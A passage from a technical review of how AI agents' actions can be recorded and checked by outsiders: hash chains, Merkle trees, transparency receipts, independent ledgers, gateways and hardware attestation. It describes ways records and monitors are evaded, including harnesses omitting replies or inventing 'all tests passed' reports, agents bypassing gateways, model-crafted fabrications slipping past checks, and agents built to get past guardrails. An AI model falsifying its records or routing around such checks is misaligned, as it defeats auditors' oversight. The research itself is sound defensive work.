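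The newspaper notice is an example of an externally held checkpoint. This is a copy of the head, usually with the number of entries, that someone outside the operator's control keeps. For the log above, the checkpoint would be h₄ and the number 4. A customer can also hold a checkpoint.

### Four ways to falsify the log

The operator might change entry 2 to "opened the holiday folder" and leave everything else alone. This edit is detectable because the new entry no longer produces the stored h₂. A more careful editor would also recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄, making the chain consistent again. Detecting the edit would then require a checkpoint, or a signature if the editor lacked the key.

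Deleting entry 4 is easier because the other three entries still form a valid chain that ends in h₃, with no gap in their sequence numbers. The operator signed h₃ before entry 4 existed and can present that old signature, along with any timestamp the signature received at the time. Only a checkpoint that covers all four entries exposes the deletion.

The operator could also write four harmless entries, hash them and sign the new chain. The new log would be internally consistent. New timestamps would carry today's date, which would be suspicious only if the operator had promised to timestamp every entry within a minute. A checkpoint with the old h₄ would reveal the replacement because it wouldn't match the new h₄.

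Finally, the harness might never write entry 4. The chain, signatures, timestamps and checkpoint would then all be genuine but cover only three entries, so none of them would reveal the omission, as Zhao's corollary on integrity and completeness implies.

In this table, each column keeps the protections of the columns to its left.

| Change | Hash chain | Plus operator's signatures | Plus trusted timestamps | Plus outside checkpoint |
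|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 only | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Edit entry 2 and recompute hashes, without the key | Missed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Delete entry 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Exposed if the checkpoint covers entry 4 |
| Rewrite and re-sign the whole chain | Missed | Missed | Exposed only if late dates are suspicious | Exposed for entries the checkpoint covers |
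| Never write entry 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A checkpoint does not protect log entries made after it. If the customer collects a checkpoint every night, the operator can alter that day's entries without detection until the next collection.

### Merkle trees make checking cheap

Checking a hash chain is slow because the operator has to supply everything that came after an old entry to prove that it belongs under the current head. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving that a randomly chosen entry belongs in a log of 80 million events would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB.

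They used a Merkle tree instead, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, and so on up to a single root. With four entries, let ℓ₁ to ℓ₄ be the entries' own hashes. Then:

a = H(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂), b = H(ℓ₃ ‖ ℓ₄), root = H(a ‖ b)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies entry 3, ℓ₄ and a. The checker hashes entry 3 to get ℓ₃, combines it with ℓ₄ to get b, and combines a with b to get the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. For the log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach got proofs of about 3 KB.

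The tree can also show that the operator has only appended to a log. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries, which in a common version of the tree is H(a ‖ ℓ₃). The operator supplies a, ℓ₃ and ℓ₄. The auditor computes the old root from the first two values and the new root from all three. If both match, the first three entries are the same as before. A chain with the same checkpoints would expose the same changes, but checking a tree takes less work, so the auditor can check more often.

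Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that an operator can also prove it has handed over every entry of a given kind. For example, the harness could mark each entry about an external email, and the tree would carry the marks up to the root. An auditor who asked for all the marked entries could then tell if the operator held one back. However, the proof doesn't cover emails that were never logged, and it relies on whoever wrote the entries to mark them correctly.

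The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. Few agents act that fast. The more serious burden is that somebody has to audit the log. A log-keeper that knows nobody will check a particular head can tamper freely with the entries under that head. It can also keep two logs and show different ones to different customers, with valid signatures on both. The customers will find out only if they or their auditors compare the heads they received.

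### What each mechanism supports

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes a format for evidence claims that provides a systematic way to state these limits. The paper's worked example is a record that a human analyst approved an agent's action.

A tamper-evident log can show that someone recorded an approval. To guard against someone later denying or altering the record, the record is signed and refers to the one before it, and its hash is stored outside the log. This assumes that the approver's key was valid, that the logging path was working, and that the approver's role and the policy's text are available to check. The record does not by itself establish that the approver had the authority to approve anything, or that approving was wise.

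The paper assesses many mechanisms this way, and five matter most here. An "anchor" is any outside commitment, such as a timestamp or an entry in a public log.

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it assumes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches the one committed to earlier | The record still exists, and everyone converts it to bytes in the same way | That the record is true or complete |
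| Anchor | The commitment existed by a certain time | The anchoring system is available and others can check it | When the event happened, or what caused it |
| Signature | A specific key signed the record | The key belongs to the right party and is safe | The signer's honesty, intent or legal responsibility |
| Sequence reference | The declared order of the records | Someone controls the numbering and can detect gaps | Real-world causation, or that nothing happened in parallel |
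| Logger | The event passed through the logging path | Nothing can silently bypass the logger | That the logger captured every relevant event |

The paper also proposes measuring coverage as C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have a record and M is the number that do. If a mail gateway delivered 40 external emails that each required an approval record, and the log has valid records for 38, then C = 0.95. As with Nian and colleagues' share of recorded actions, N has to come from outside the log. A perfect score shows only that every expected record exists.

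Anchoring each record as soon as it is created dates it more precisely than anchoring records in batches, but it costs more and reveals more about the operator's activity. The paper is purely conceptual and does not test any system, but its table is a convenient way to check the claims made for other designs.

### Right to History: a log of submitted actions

*Right to History* argues that people are entitled to a verifiable record of everything AI agents do on their computers. It implements the record in PunkGo, a program it calls a kernel. Agents submit their actions to the kernel, which checks each action against the agent's permissions and budget, adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

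The paper gives proof sketches for five guarantees and tests each one. The tampering test logged five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The altered entry failed verification against the original root hash, which the tester still had. On a personal computer, the owner usually has administrator access and could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the tree. The paper excludes this attack from its scope, but acknowledges that someone outside would need to hold the roots to detect conflicting versions of the log. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose but doesn't yet publish them. The log could therefore help an owner investigate an agent, but a bank in a dispute with the owner would have little reason to trust it.

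The completeness guarantee covers only actions that an agent submits and that pass the permission and budget checks. In one test, agents submitted 20 actions, and the five that targeted forbidden files left no entries in the log. The log therefore can't support a claim that an agent never tried to reach those files. The process the paper describes rejects forbidden actions before deducting anything from the agent's budget, which contradicts the paper's argument that attempts use up the budget and so limit probing. The paper does say that an operator could choose to log rejections.

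A bigger problem is that the agent, not the kernel, runs the commands. The agent then reports the exit code and the hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks the format of this report, but not whether the hashes correspond to real inputs and outputs. An agent could run a command without reporting it, or report one it never ran. So the assumption that nothing can bypass the logger fails unless something else confines the agent.

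The paper compares this to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, which also records claims without checking that they are correct. But major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless, while a command works just as well if it is never logged.

PunkGo adds little overhead. It recorded an action in a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds and handled about 400 actions per second. With 10,000 entries, a proof that an entry is in the log was 448 bytes and took 19 milliseconds. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the program loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry. The paper describes this as a fixable engineering problem.

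### halo-record: a chain that the vendor holds

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool that Brian Kuan wrote for companies that sell agents. A vendor adds the tool to an agent with one line of Python, and the tool writes a chained record of each tool call, model call, data access and approval. According to the tool's documentation, *halo-record*, the result is an audit trail that "the vendor runs but cannot edit".

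The same documentation openly acknowledges that an operator can remove an embarrassing day's records and re-seal the chain, or never record an action at all. Yet it claims that a chain the operator holds proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries. When Kuan, posting as brian_kuan, announced the tool in *Show HN*, a commenter asked why the operator couldn't edit an entry and re-seal the chain in the same way. The operator could, because anyone can verify the chain without a secret and can therefore rebuild it without one. Kuan replied that outside checkpoints would solve the problem, and that a customer would notice if the vendor missed one.

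The party that holds these checkpoints is called a witness. It stores only the number of records and the head, which is enough to expose the deletion or rewriting of any record it has covered. One of the tool's commands compares the log with the witness's checkpoints and returns a "completeness verdict". This name is misleading, because the command can show that the log still contains what it contained at the last checkpoint, but not that the recorder captured everything the agent did. Kuan seems aware of the problem, because when another developer in the thread described a scheme in which vendors commit in advance to what they will deliver, he objected that it would miss "the thing nobody put on the list".

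A vendor that acts as its own witness proves nothing to its customers. Zorz reports that Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness service, and that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

The tool keeps a hash and a redacted summary of each action's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. This protects customers' data, but the summary can leave out a field that a policy check needs, such as an email's recipient. The auditor would then have to get the original arguments from the vendor and confirm that they match the hash.

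### Registering records with a transparency service

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has received many proposals for agent records. One of them, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), compares itself with at least seven others that sign or chain records, including one that gives the log to an independent custodian. Most of these are individual drafts, not IETF standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it.

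*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tiers of assurance. The lower tier is a self-attested record, which the agent or its operator signs and an interested party keeps. The paper considers this a reasonable default, but not enough by itself for a regulator, insurer or business partner who doesn't trust the operator. To reach the higher tier, the operator registers the record, or its hash, with a transparency service based on SCITT, an IETF architecture. The service adds the signed statement to its log under a public policy and returns a receipt that anyone can check.

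According to the draft, a receipt shows that a signed claim existed at a given time, but not that the claim is true. Registration also does not guarantee that the operator recorded every action, or that no contradictory record exists elsewhere. Almost the same limits apply to anchors in the evidence model. But the draft also says that a receipt lets an outsider verify "non-equivocation", which normally means that nobody is showing different versions to different people. This is consistent with the limits above only if "non-equivocation" refers to the service. A receipt may show that the service has a single log, but an operator could still register two conflicting accounts of the same email in it.

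If the operator in the earlier example had registered each entry when writing it, the operator could not later change an entry undetected. The operator could still hide the deletion of entry 4 by withholding both the entry and its receipt. To detect this, an auditor would need to be able to ask the service how many records the operator had registered.

A receipt shows only that a record existed when the receipt was issued. If an operator waits for a dispute before getting one, it could rewrite the record first. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026), a companion draft on verification, suggests that operators can save money by getting a receipt only when they need one. This works if an operator can tell at the time that an action is important.

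The drafts do set some useful rules for records. In contrast to PunkGo's default, Mih and colleagues require records of blocked and refused actions as well as successful ones. An effect may be recorded as confirmed only if the record includes a hash of the response actually received. Otherwise, the record can support at most the claim that the agent sent the request. Even after registration, the record of an effect is still the operator's account rather than an independent observation, and the draft does not address parties that refuse to record their own actions.

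Without agreed rules for storing a record as bytes, someone checking its hash could mistake an untouched record for a forgery. A computer can store the same record as different strings of bytes, for example by writing a number as 10 or 10.0, and these have different hashes. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of a shared set of test cases. The causes included different rules about which fields to leave out, how to treat absent fields and which numbers to accept.

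Mih therefore wants any two conforming checkers to return the same result from the same bytes, and tests to confirm that a checker rejects defective records. Mih and colleagues have published a first set of 27 test cases: one valid set of records, thirteen with a defect, and thirteen controls with the defect removed. A check can return "pass", "fail", "not evaluated", "unsupported" or "indeterminate", and only "pass" counts as a pass. The cases remain provisional until a second, independently maintained program reproduces all the expected results.

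## Who must write the record for an outsider to check it?

Chaining or registering a log protects whatever the operator wrote in it. To find out whether that account was accurate, an outsider needs to compare it with something written by someone other than the operator. *Hearsay*, the study behind the SWE-agent example above, tested whether a person who was not present at an agent's run could check the record of it, first using only what the harness wrote and then using a second record kept outside the harness.

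### What agent frameworks keep

An audit of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's codex and Google's gemini-cli, found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself writes that log. One of the three added a checksum, which the framework also computes. The other thirteen kept no such log.

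A language model did the audit by reading each framework's source code and quoting a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. People mostly checked other properties, so the result depends largely on models reading code. The audit also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects had almost no development in the past year.

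Nian and colleagues argue that projects with basic security gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. They report that an automated scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure the quality of the projects' logs.

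A framework could easily add a hash chain to its own log, and *Hearsay* tested whether that would help, in the experiment Zhao cites. It added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never produced, reporting that all the tests had passed. The chain caught none of the 28 falsehoods because aider had computed it over the false text.

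SWE-agent's records can omit tool calls even without such interference. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the runs had at least one missing call. The harness had refused nearly all of the missing calls, either because the model sent several at once, as in the earlier example, or because a call contained an unsupported argument. Since the refused calls never ran, their absence matters little for establishing what the agent did, but it matters much more for checking a claim that the agent never tried to do something.

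The researchers compared 365 unaltered records with their outside ledger and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. A reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is one of the 33.

### What a reader can tell from one record

The researchers tested whether a careful reader could make up for the lack of a second record. They had five harnesses attempt fourteen programming tasks twice each, for a total of 140 runs. Three models from different companies then read the records and answered questions about what had gone wrong in the code. The models also received the output of the failing test from before the run and the changes made to the code by the end of it, neither of which the harness had written.

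The models had to quote the passages they relied on and label as "corroborated" those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then worked out who had written each passage. In a separate test, the researchers removed, rewrote or added one message in each of 115 records and asked readers whether someone had altered the record.

| Reader | Named the fault | Citations it called corroborated | Citations the rule found corroborated | Altered records it flagged | Clean records it flagged |
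|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when it had only the final code. But every model overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how well its evidence was corroborated, even though the rule for corroboration was generous and counted tool output that the harness itself had filed. Only 16% to 22% of citations rested on material from outside the harness, partly by design, because there were only two such items to cite.

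Gemini flagged the largest number of altered records, but it also flagged two in five of the untouched ones. The researchers had refined the alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, so the results apply more to careful forgeries than to clumsy ones.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. Sonnet and DeepSeek read the falsified aider records, along with honest ones, and were asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, calling 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones unfaithful.

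Both models did better with the invented test report, which Sonnet caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the researchers asked Sonnet only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented report as the agent's own statement all 14 times.

A stronger model would probably find more inconsistencies. But some omissions leave a record that an honest run could also have produced, and no reader can detect those omissions from the record alone.

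### A second record at two boundaries

The remedy in *Hearsay* relies on the fact that a useful harness must exchange messages with the model and act on its environment. A second writer can keep a record at both of these boundaries. *Hearsay* cites earlier work on distributed systems in which each party keeps its own record of what happened, such as PeerReview, a 2007 system by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel.

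At the model boundary, a proxy forwards all messages between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply. At the environment boundary, a monitor in the sandbox (the closed-off area where the agent runs) logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Both logs go into a ledger that the harness can't write to. A third program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, which exposes any later edits.

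After the run, a script splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, one tool call's arguments or one tool's output. The script then compares the units with the ledger in both directions:

1. It looks for each unit of the ledger's model traffic in the harness's record. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission.
2. It looks for each unit of the harness's record in the ledger. A unit that is missing from the ledger is either an invention or a rewritten version of something real.

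In the aider test, the first comparison found all 14 missing replies and the second found all 14 invented test reports. Neither comparison needs a reader's judgement. This matters because giving the ledger to the model readers hardly changed how often they named the fault.

The second comparison needs exceptions because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes between them and the model. For example, a run may end before the harness sends the last tool output to the model. The researchers defined each exception by its place in the record's structure rather than by its wording, which a forger could imitate.

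### How well the comparison works

The researchers developed their rules on the 140 original runs, so they needed new records for a fair test. They produced one set by repeating the tasks with DeepSeek's model driving the harnesses. They produced another with GPT-5.5, this time fixing all the rules and exceptions before the runs began. In both sets, the script had access to only one record at a time, as an auditor would.

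| Test | Altered records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exceptions; 37 with only those named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two harnesses added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure for the DeepSeek runs is ambiguous, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after seeing those records. The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence. The script reported omissions in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those calls. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatches, since the script flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with ledgers from different tasks.

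The 52 in the last row depends on a correction. The planned script could not properly read one harness's database export, so it found only 3 of that harness's 8 omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the script found all 8.

They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the script would miss. Over two rounds, 35 of its 100 attempts got past the original check. The researchers repaired the check after the first round, and the repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second.

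A harness might also deceive the model. If a test fails, the harness could tell the model that it passed and write the same thing in its record. Comparing the record with the model traffic would then find nothing wrong. The researchers built such a harness and ran it 14 times. In 11 of those runs, a test failed and the harness reported a pass. The monitor had logged each test process's exit code, which shows whether the process succeeded. The monitor exposed the false report in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

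The model boundary shows what passed between the harness and the model, and the environment boundary shows what took place. Outside a sandbox, other organisations often keep the environment's records, such as a bank's statement or a recipient's mail server log. These are harder for the operator to alter, but they miss actions that never reach those organisations, such as reading a confidential file. The *Hearsay* monitor logged changes to files but not reads. If the harness passed a file's contents to the model, however, they would appear in the model traffic.

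Someone trustworthy still has to keep the ledger. In these experiments the operator ran the sandbox and could have rewritten the ledger. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316, so for the rest the only available record was the operator's. The provider's copies also don't directly record what happened in the environment, and they aren't independent if the company that serves the model also runs the agent.

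The approach has other limits. The script doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes. If a harness changes the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model, the ledger contains only the exit code to compare it with. All the tasks were programming tasks that took at most seven minutes, in a sandbox that one team controlled. The approach also assumes that the harness can reach the model and the internet only through the proxy. The researchers enforced this with network isolation stricter than most companies use for their agents, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 main GPT-5.5 runs.

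### Gateways that check before they record

The *Hearsay* ledger only observes. A gateway can also stop an action, and can record a decision before the action takes effect. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one such gateway, Aegis, as a firewall and audit layer for agents. It sits between the model's choice of a tool call and the software that would run it.

Aegis extracts the text from each call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a signed, hash-chained log. It also logs blocked calls, so an auditor can see what the agent attempted.

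Nian and colleagues use Aegis to argue that this kind of checking is practical. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and a model usually takes seconds to reply, so speed is no great obstacle. The attack result is weaker evidence, because 48 hand-picked attacks can't show how Aegis would handle new ones, and because two of Aegis's developers co-wrote the paper that reports the figures.

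A signed gateway log is not an independent record if the team that runs the agent also administers the gateway and holds its signing key, because an outsider is still relying on that team's word. In a large company, a separate security department might run the gateway, which would help an internal auditor more than a customer.

Gateways can also lose records when something breaks. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. The service saves each decision to a database before answering, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Every decision that a client received was in the log exactly once.

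For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting so that the service could answer before its record was on disk. Over five runs in which the database crashed, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but its hash chain still verified each time.

Saving first limits how quickly the system can make decisions. On Shaw's laptop, one customer organisation could get a median of about 58 decisions per second before delays became too long, which could constrain a company with thousands of agents. The guarantee also depends on what happens after an error. The operator can have the agent's software refuse the call or, as the product does by default, let it run and leave a marker that no decision was available.

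An entry in such a log is evidence of a decision, but the action itself may not have happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests were logged although the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's normal deadline. A strict client would have refused those calls. An auditor who counted "allow" entries would therefore count some actions that never happened, so a log of completed deliveries is better for counting emails than a log of permissions.

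### Paths around the gateway

Shaw assumed that every call reached the service. If an agent can bypass the gateway, even a perfectly reliable log won't contain the actions it takes that way. By Zhao's coverage corollary, no sound rule can then support a claim about every action.

To examine how serious this problem is, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect and eight common arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. A basic gateway for calls to remote tools was certain to check only one of the 15. Five paths escaped every arrangement except monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

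Most of these results come from analysing the designs. The experiments covered four of the 15 paths, using a separate kernel sensor to record what happened, and their results matched the analysis. One test combined a gateway with the harness's own permission checks. The two controls checked all seven tool calls, but the workload's other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked.

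A kernel-level control checked seven of the eight actions that the other arrangement missed, but none of the seven tool calls. Together, the two would apparently have missed only one network message on this workload.

The two kinds of record also contain different information. A gateway can log an email's recipient and attachment, while a kernel monitor might log only that some program connected to a mail server. The kernel's record could reveal that an email is missing from the gateway's log, but it couldn't show whether the email complied with policy.

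Operators can also close the other paths. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked direct network connections, the kernel sensor confirmed that the agent's attempts failed. *Hearsay* takes the same approach by isolating its harnesses. For a claim about every external email, blocking every route except the gateway is probably easier than monitoring them all.

### Reconciling two records

Suppose an operator has done this for email, and an auditor wants to check one week. The agent's log lists 200 external emails, and the gateway's log lists 204 deliveries from the agent's account. The auditor has to match individual emails by recipient, attachment hash and time, because close totals can hide mismatches. This produces 196 pairs and leaves eight deliveries with no entry in the agent's log and four entries with no delivery.

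The gateway also records which program sent each email. It shows that an employee's mail program sent three of the eight unmatched deliveries. The agent sent the other five and did not log them.

The gateway's list of rejected messages explains three of the four entries with no delivery. The fourth matches no other record. The harness may have logged an email that never existed, or the email may have failed before it reached the gateway. The email may also have left by an unknown route, in which case the gateway's log is incomplete too. The auditor should resolve this entry before relying on the gateway for anything else.

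If it turns out that the email never left, the agent sent 201 external emails that week. With M = 196 of them in the log and N = 201, the coverage ratio from *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* is:

C = M / N = 196 / 201 ≈ 0.975

N can't come from the log itself. If the log omits k of the N emails, an auditor who estimates N by counting the log's entries gets a ratio of (N − k) / (N − k), which is 1 however many emails are missing. With an outside count, the ratio is (N − k) / N, which falls as k rises.

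The omissions can also change whether the approval claim holds. Suppose all 200 entries in the agent's log match a grant in the authorisation server's log, but two of the five unlogged emails have none. Someone checking only the agent's log would find that a person approved 100% of external emails, but checking the gateway's log would reveal the two without a grant. If the grant log is complete, those two went out without approval, which contradicts the operator's claim.

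*An Evidence Model* suggests taking N from an independently written rule about which events require a record, from a description of the workflow, or from a gateway's rules. Several records of one event count only once towards M. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents' actions, proposes a similar test. It would measure the share of calls observed by the receiving services that have a record in the log, including when parts of the system fail. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect.

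### What a random sample supports

A computer can match every delivery to a grant, so there is little reason to sample for a check like that. Sampling is more useful when a person has to read each item, for example to judge whether an email revealed a customer's identity.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 actions at random and finds no violations. If a share p of all actions broke the policy, the chance of drawing 300 without a violation would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below roughly 1%. For larger samples with no violations, the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 sampled actions.

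This is much weaker than a claim about every action. If the agent sent 10,000 emails, the result is compatible with nearly a hundred violations. If there was only one violation, a sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 emails.

*Hearsay* reports no false alarms in its 84 clean GPT-5.5 records. By the same arithmetic, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5% if those records were a random sample. They came from fourteen chosen tasks, so the rate could be even higher for other kinds of work.

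All of this assumes the sample is drawn from the independent list. In the week of 201 emails, someone who used the agent's log instead could read all 200 entries without seeing the two emails that nobody approved.

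## What can attestation prove about an agent?

Outsiders distrust a harness's records partly because the operator can change the harness. They would have more reason to trust the records if they could establish that the harness was an approved, unmodified program. Attestation offers a way to do this, but the word can mean either a statement about an action, signed by software, or a report about loaded code, signed by a processor. A vendor that advertises an "attested" agent could mean either.

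### Signed receipts for actions

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) uses "attestation" for receipts. A wrapper sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper hashes the arguments, forwards the call and hashes the result. A small local service then signs a receipt with six parts:

R = (identifier, tool, hash of arguments, hash of result, time, signature)

The receipts go into a log, where rule checkers and small models compare them with a written statement of what the agent may do. If an action looks wrong, the system can cut off the agent's tools or prompt the agent to justify the action.

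Gupta describes a receipt as proof of what the agent executed, and says the agent can't act undetected because every valid tool call passes through the wrapper. As with a gateway's log, an outsider can rely on these claims only if the operator doesn't hold the signing key and the agent has no path around the wrapper.

In 150 test episodes, the system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for simple log monitoring. These results deserve little weight because the paper's text and tables disagree. The text reports a 12.4% improvement over log monitoring, while the figures in the table work out to 45%. The text also gives a false alarm rate below 7%, while the table gives 9%.

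### Remote attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, the signature comes from the processor rather than the operator's software. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent the machine's other software from reading or altering it. Suppose a customer approved version 3 of a vendor's document agent and wants to know whether the vendor is running it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the main checks.

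Attestation starts as the TEE boots, when the hardware hashes the code and configuration it loads. The resulting measurement, m, changes if anyone alters a single byte. The customer can't learn anything from m yet, because it exists only on the vendor's machine. Anyone who uses m later must assume that the hardware computed it correctly and that it covers everything important. A prompt or tool that the program loads afterwards is outside m, unless the program hashes it and reports the hash.

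Next, the customer sends a challenge, a fresh random number n. Any report that contains n must be newer than the challenge, so the vendor can't reuse an old report from when it was running the approved version. The customer assumes only that the vendor couldn't predict n. But the report soon goes out of date, since the vendor could shut down the TEE a minute later and start something else.

The processor then signs a report containing m and n with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer checks the signature and certificate to confirm that a certified key signed this measurement after the challenge. To conclude that a genuine TEE loaded the code, the customer must also assume that the key has never left the chip.

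To find out which program m stands for, the customer compares it with a reference value. Ideally, the customer or someone it trusts computes this value by compiling the published source code of version 3 and hashing the result. If the hashes match, the vendor's machine loaded that exact program. The customer also relies on people to have read the source code and kept the list of approved hashes up to date. If the reference value comes from the vendor, a match shows only that the machine loaded a program with the hash the vendor supplied.

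So far, the customer has learned only how the program started. To connect the report to later actions, the program generates a pair of keys inside the TEE and puts the public key, pk, in the report, as in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The processor then signs (m, n, pk). The private key stays in protected memory, and the program can use it to sign a record of each action. A customer who receives a signed record of an email can conclude that the record came from a program that started as version 3. This assumes that the private key hasn't leaked, that version 3 signs only what it really does, and that nobody has taken control of the program since it started.

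The vendor can still run a second, unapproved agent on an ordinary server, and no report about the first agent will reveal it. An independent mail gateway could block the second agent's emails by accepting only those signed with an attested key. Every delivered email would then have to come from version 3, so the claim "the approved agent sent every external email in March" would be verifiable under the assumptions above.

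Attestation can also improve the agent's log. If version 3 records every tool call before running it, the vendor can't make that version skip an entry. But the vendor still controls the disk and can lose or withhold entries afterwards.

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation reports. In *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of large models, the protected virtual machine obtains a report from the GPU to confirm its configuration. The customer then has to trust two pieces of hardware, in this case one from Intel and one from Nvidia.

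### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies remote attestation to a narrow claim. Developers often say they protect their agent with a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, but a user chatting with the agent can't tell whether the developer ever switched it on.

In their design, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and controls everything that goes into or out of the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper when it loads. The developer then loads the agent itself as a secret input, so its prompts stay private. For each message x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, produces a response r and requests a signed report containing two values:

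- m, the measurement of the wrapper and guardrail
- d = Hash(x, r), which ties the report to this message and response

The user compares m with the hash of the published wrapper and recomputes d. If both match, the published guardrail ran when the agent produced this response. The user can check this without contacting the developer again.

The team built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory.

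Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. For example, a financial news agent could give users false advice along with a valid proof. The wrapper might have a bug that lets the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To reduce this risk, Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only prompts, not executable code.

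The proof covers only part of the agent. In the experiments, the language model and Llama Guard ran on outside companies' servers, which the enclave reached over the internet. The measured code specifies which service to call and can check that it reached the right one, but the attestation report can't show which model the service ran. Each proof also covers only one response, so a user who requests a proof learns nothing about other users' responses.

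### Attested evaluations

Schnabl and colleagues use the same hardware to prove an evaluation result when a model developer and an auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to reveal the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal test questions that the developer could train on. Both encrypt their files with a key that only the TEE can use. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score.

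Later, a user can talk to a model running in another TEE. The TEE first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the published statement. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit score. A company could use this signed statement in court to show that the model involved in an accident was the one auditors had tested.

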